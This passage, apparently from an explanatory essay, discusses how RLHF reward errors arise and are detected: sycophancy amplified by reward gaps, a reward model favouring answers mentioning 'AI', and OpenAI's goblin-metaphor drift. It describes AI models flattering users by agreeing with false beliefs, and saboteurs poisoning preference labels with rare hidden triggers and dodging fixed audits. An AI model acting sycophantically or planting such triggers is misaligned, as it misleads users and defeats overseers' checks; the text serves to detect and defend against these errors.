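In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. As with the hostile answers about the car maker, the effect of training depends on the reward gap $\Delta$, which here is the average reward of answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. If the penalty is strong enough that the policy changes only a little, sycophancy rises if $\Delta$ is positive and falls if it is negative. With a weaker penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can also affect the result.

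They estimated $\Delta$ by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scoring them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection then made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This test uses only the scores, so it would detect the gap equally well if saboteurs had caused it.

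### Tests that work whatever the cause

Contrast tests have the same advantage. Hahm and colleagues found the bias in their own reward model by testing it on pairs of similar answers. It scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. The four outside reward models passed this test but still selected more biased answers, so a developer also has to count how often the feature appears in the policy's answers before and after training.

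OpenAI found a much narrower unplanned error by combining slices and contrasts. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users and employees noticed the trend, although no evaluation score had collapsed. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it.

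OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from human comparisons, but the method would be the same if it did. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so a developer who finds an error in one slice of the data should check the others.

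Slice tests with trusted labels are less reliable at detecting honest errors. They would miss the effect of the false newspaper story if the trusted annotators had also believed it. They would also miss the bias towards "AI", because trusted annotators would prefer the same answers for the same good reasons.

### Where intent still matters

An attacker can adapt to a known test, but an honest annotator has no reason to. Suppose a developer checks the same tenth of all topics before every release. An honest error has about a 10% chance of falling in one of those topics, but an attacker who knows the list can avoid them all. If the developer instead draws a new random tenth each time, an error that persists through 20 releases has an 88% chance of falling in a tested topic at least once, whether it was honest or deliberate.

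Attackers can also choose a trigger that nobody would use by accident, such as a made-up phrase, which can stay hidden until the attacker uses it. Unplanned errors may depend on a feature of the prompt too, as OLMo 2's weakness to formatting instructions did, but people tend to discover such features through ordinary use.

Honest errors can be harder to deal with than sabotage. Spreading the work among more people dilutes one saboteur's labels, but not a mistake that everyone tends to make, and majority voting reinforces such a mistake. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction, though this is still a hypothesis.

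The right remedy also depends on the cause. If one annotator lied about the car maker, the developer should remove that person and check the rest of their work. If many annotators believed a false story, replacing them won't help much when the new ones have read the same newspaper. The developer would do better to give the original annotators the correct facts and ask them to relabel the 400 comparisons.
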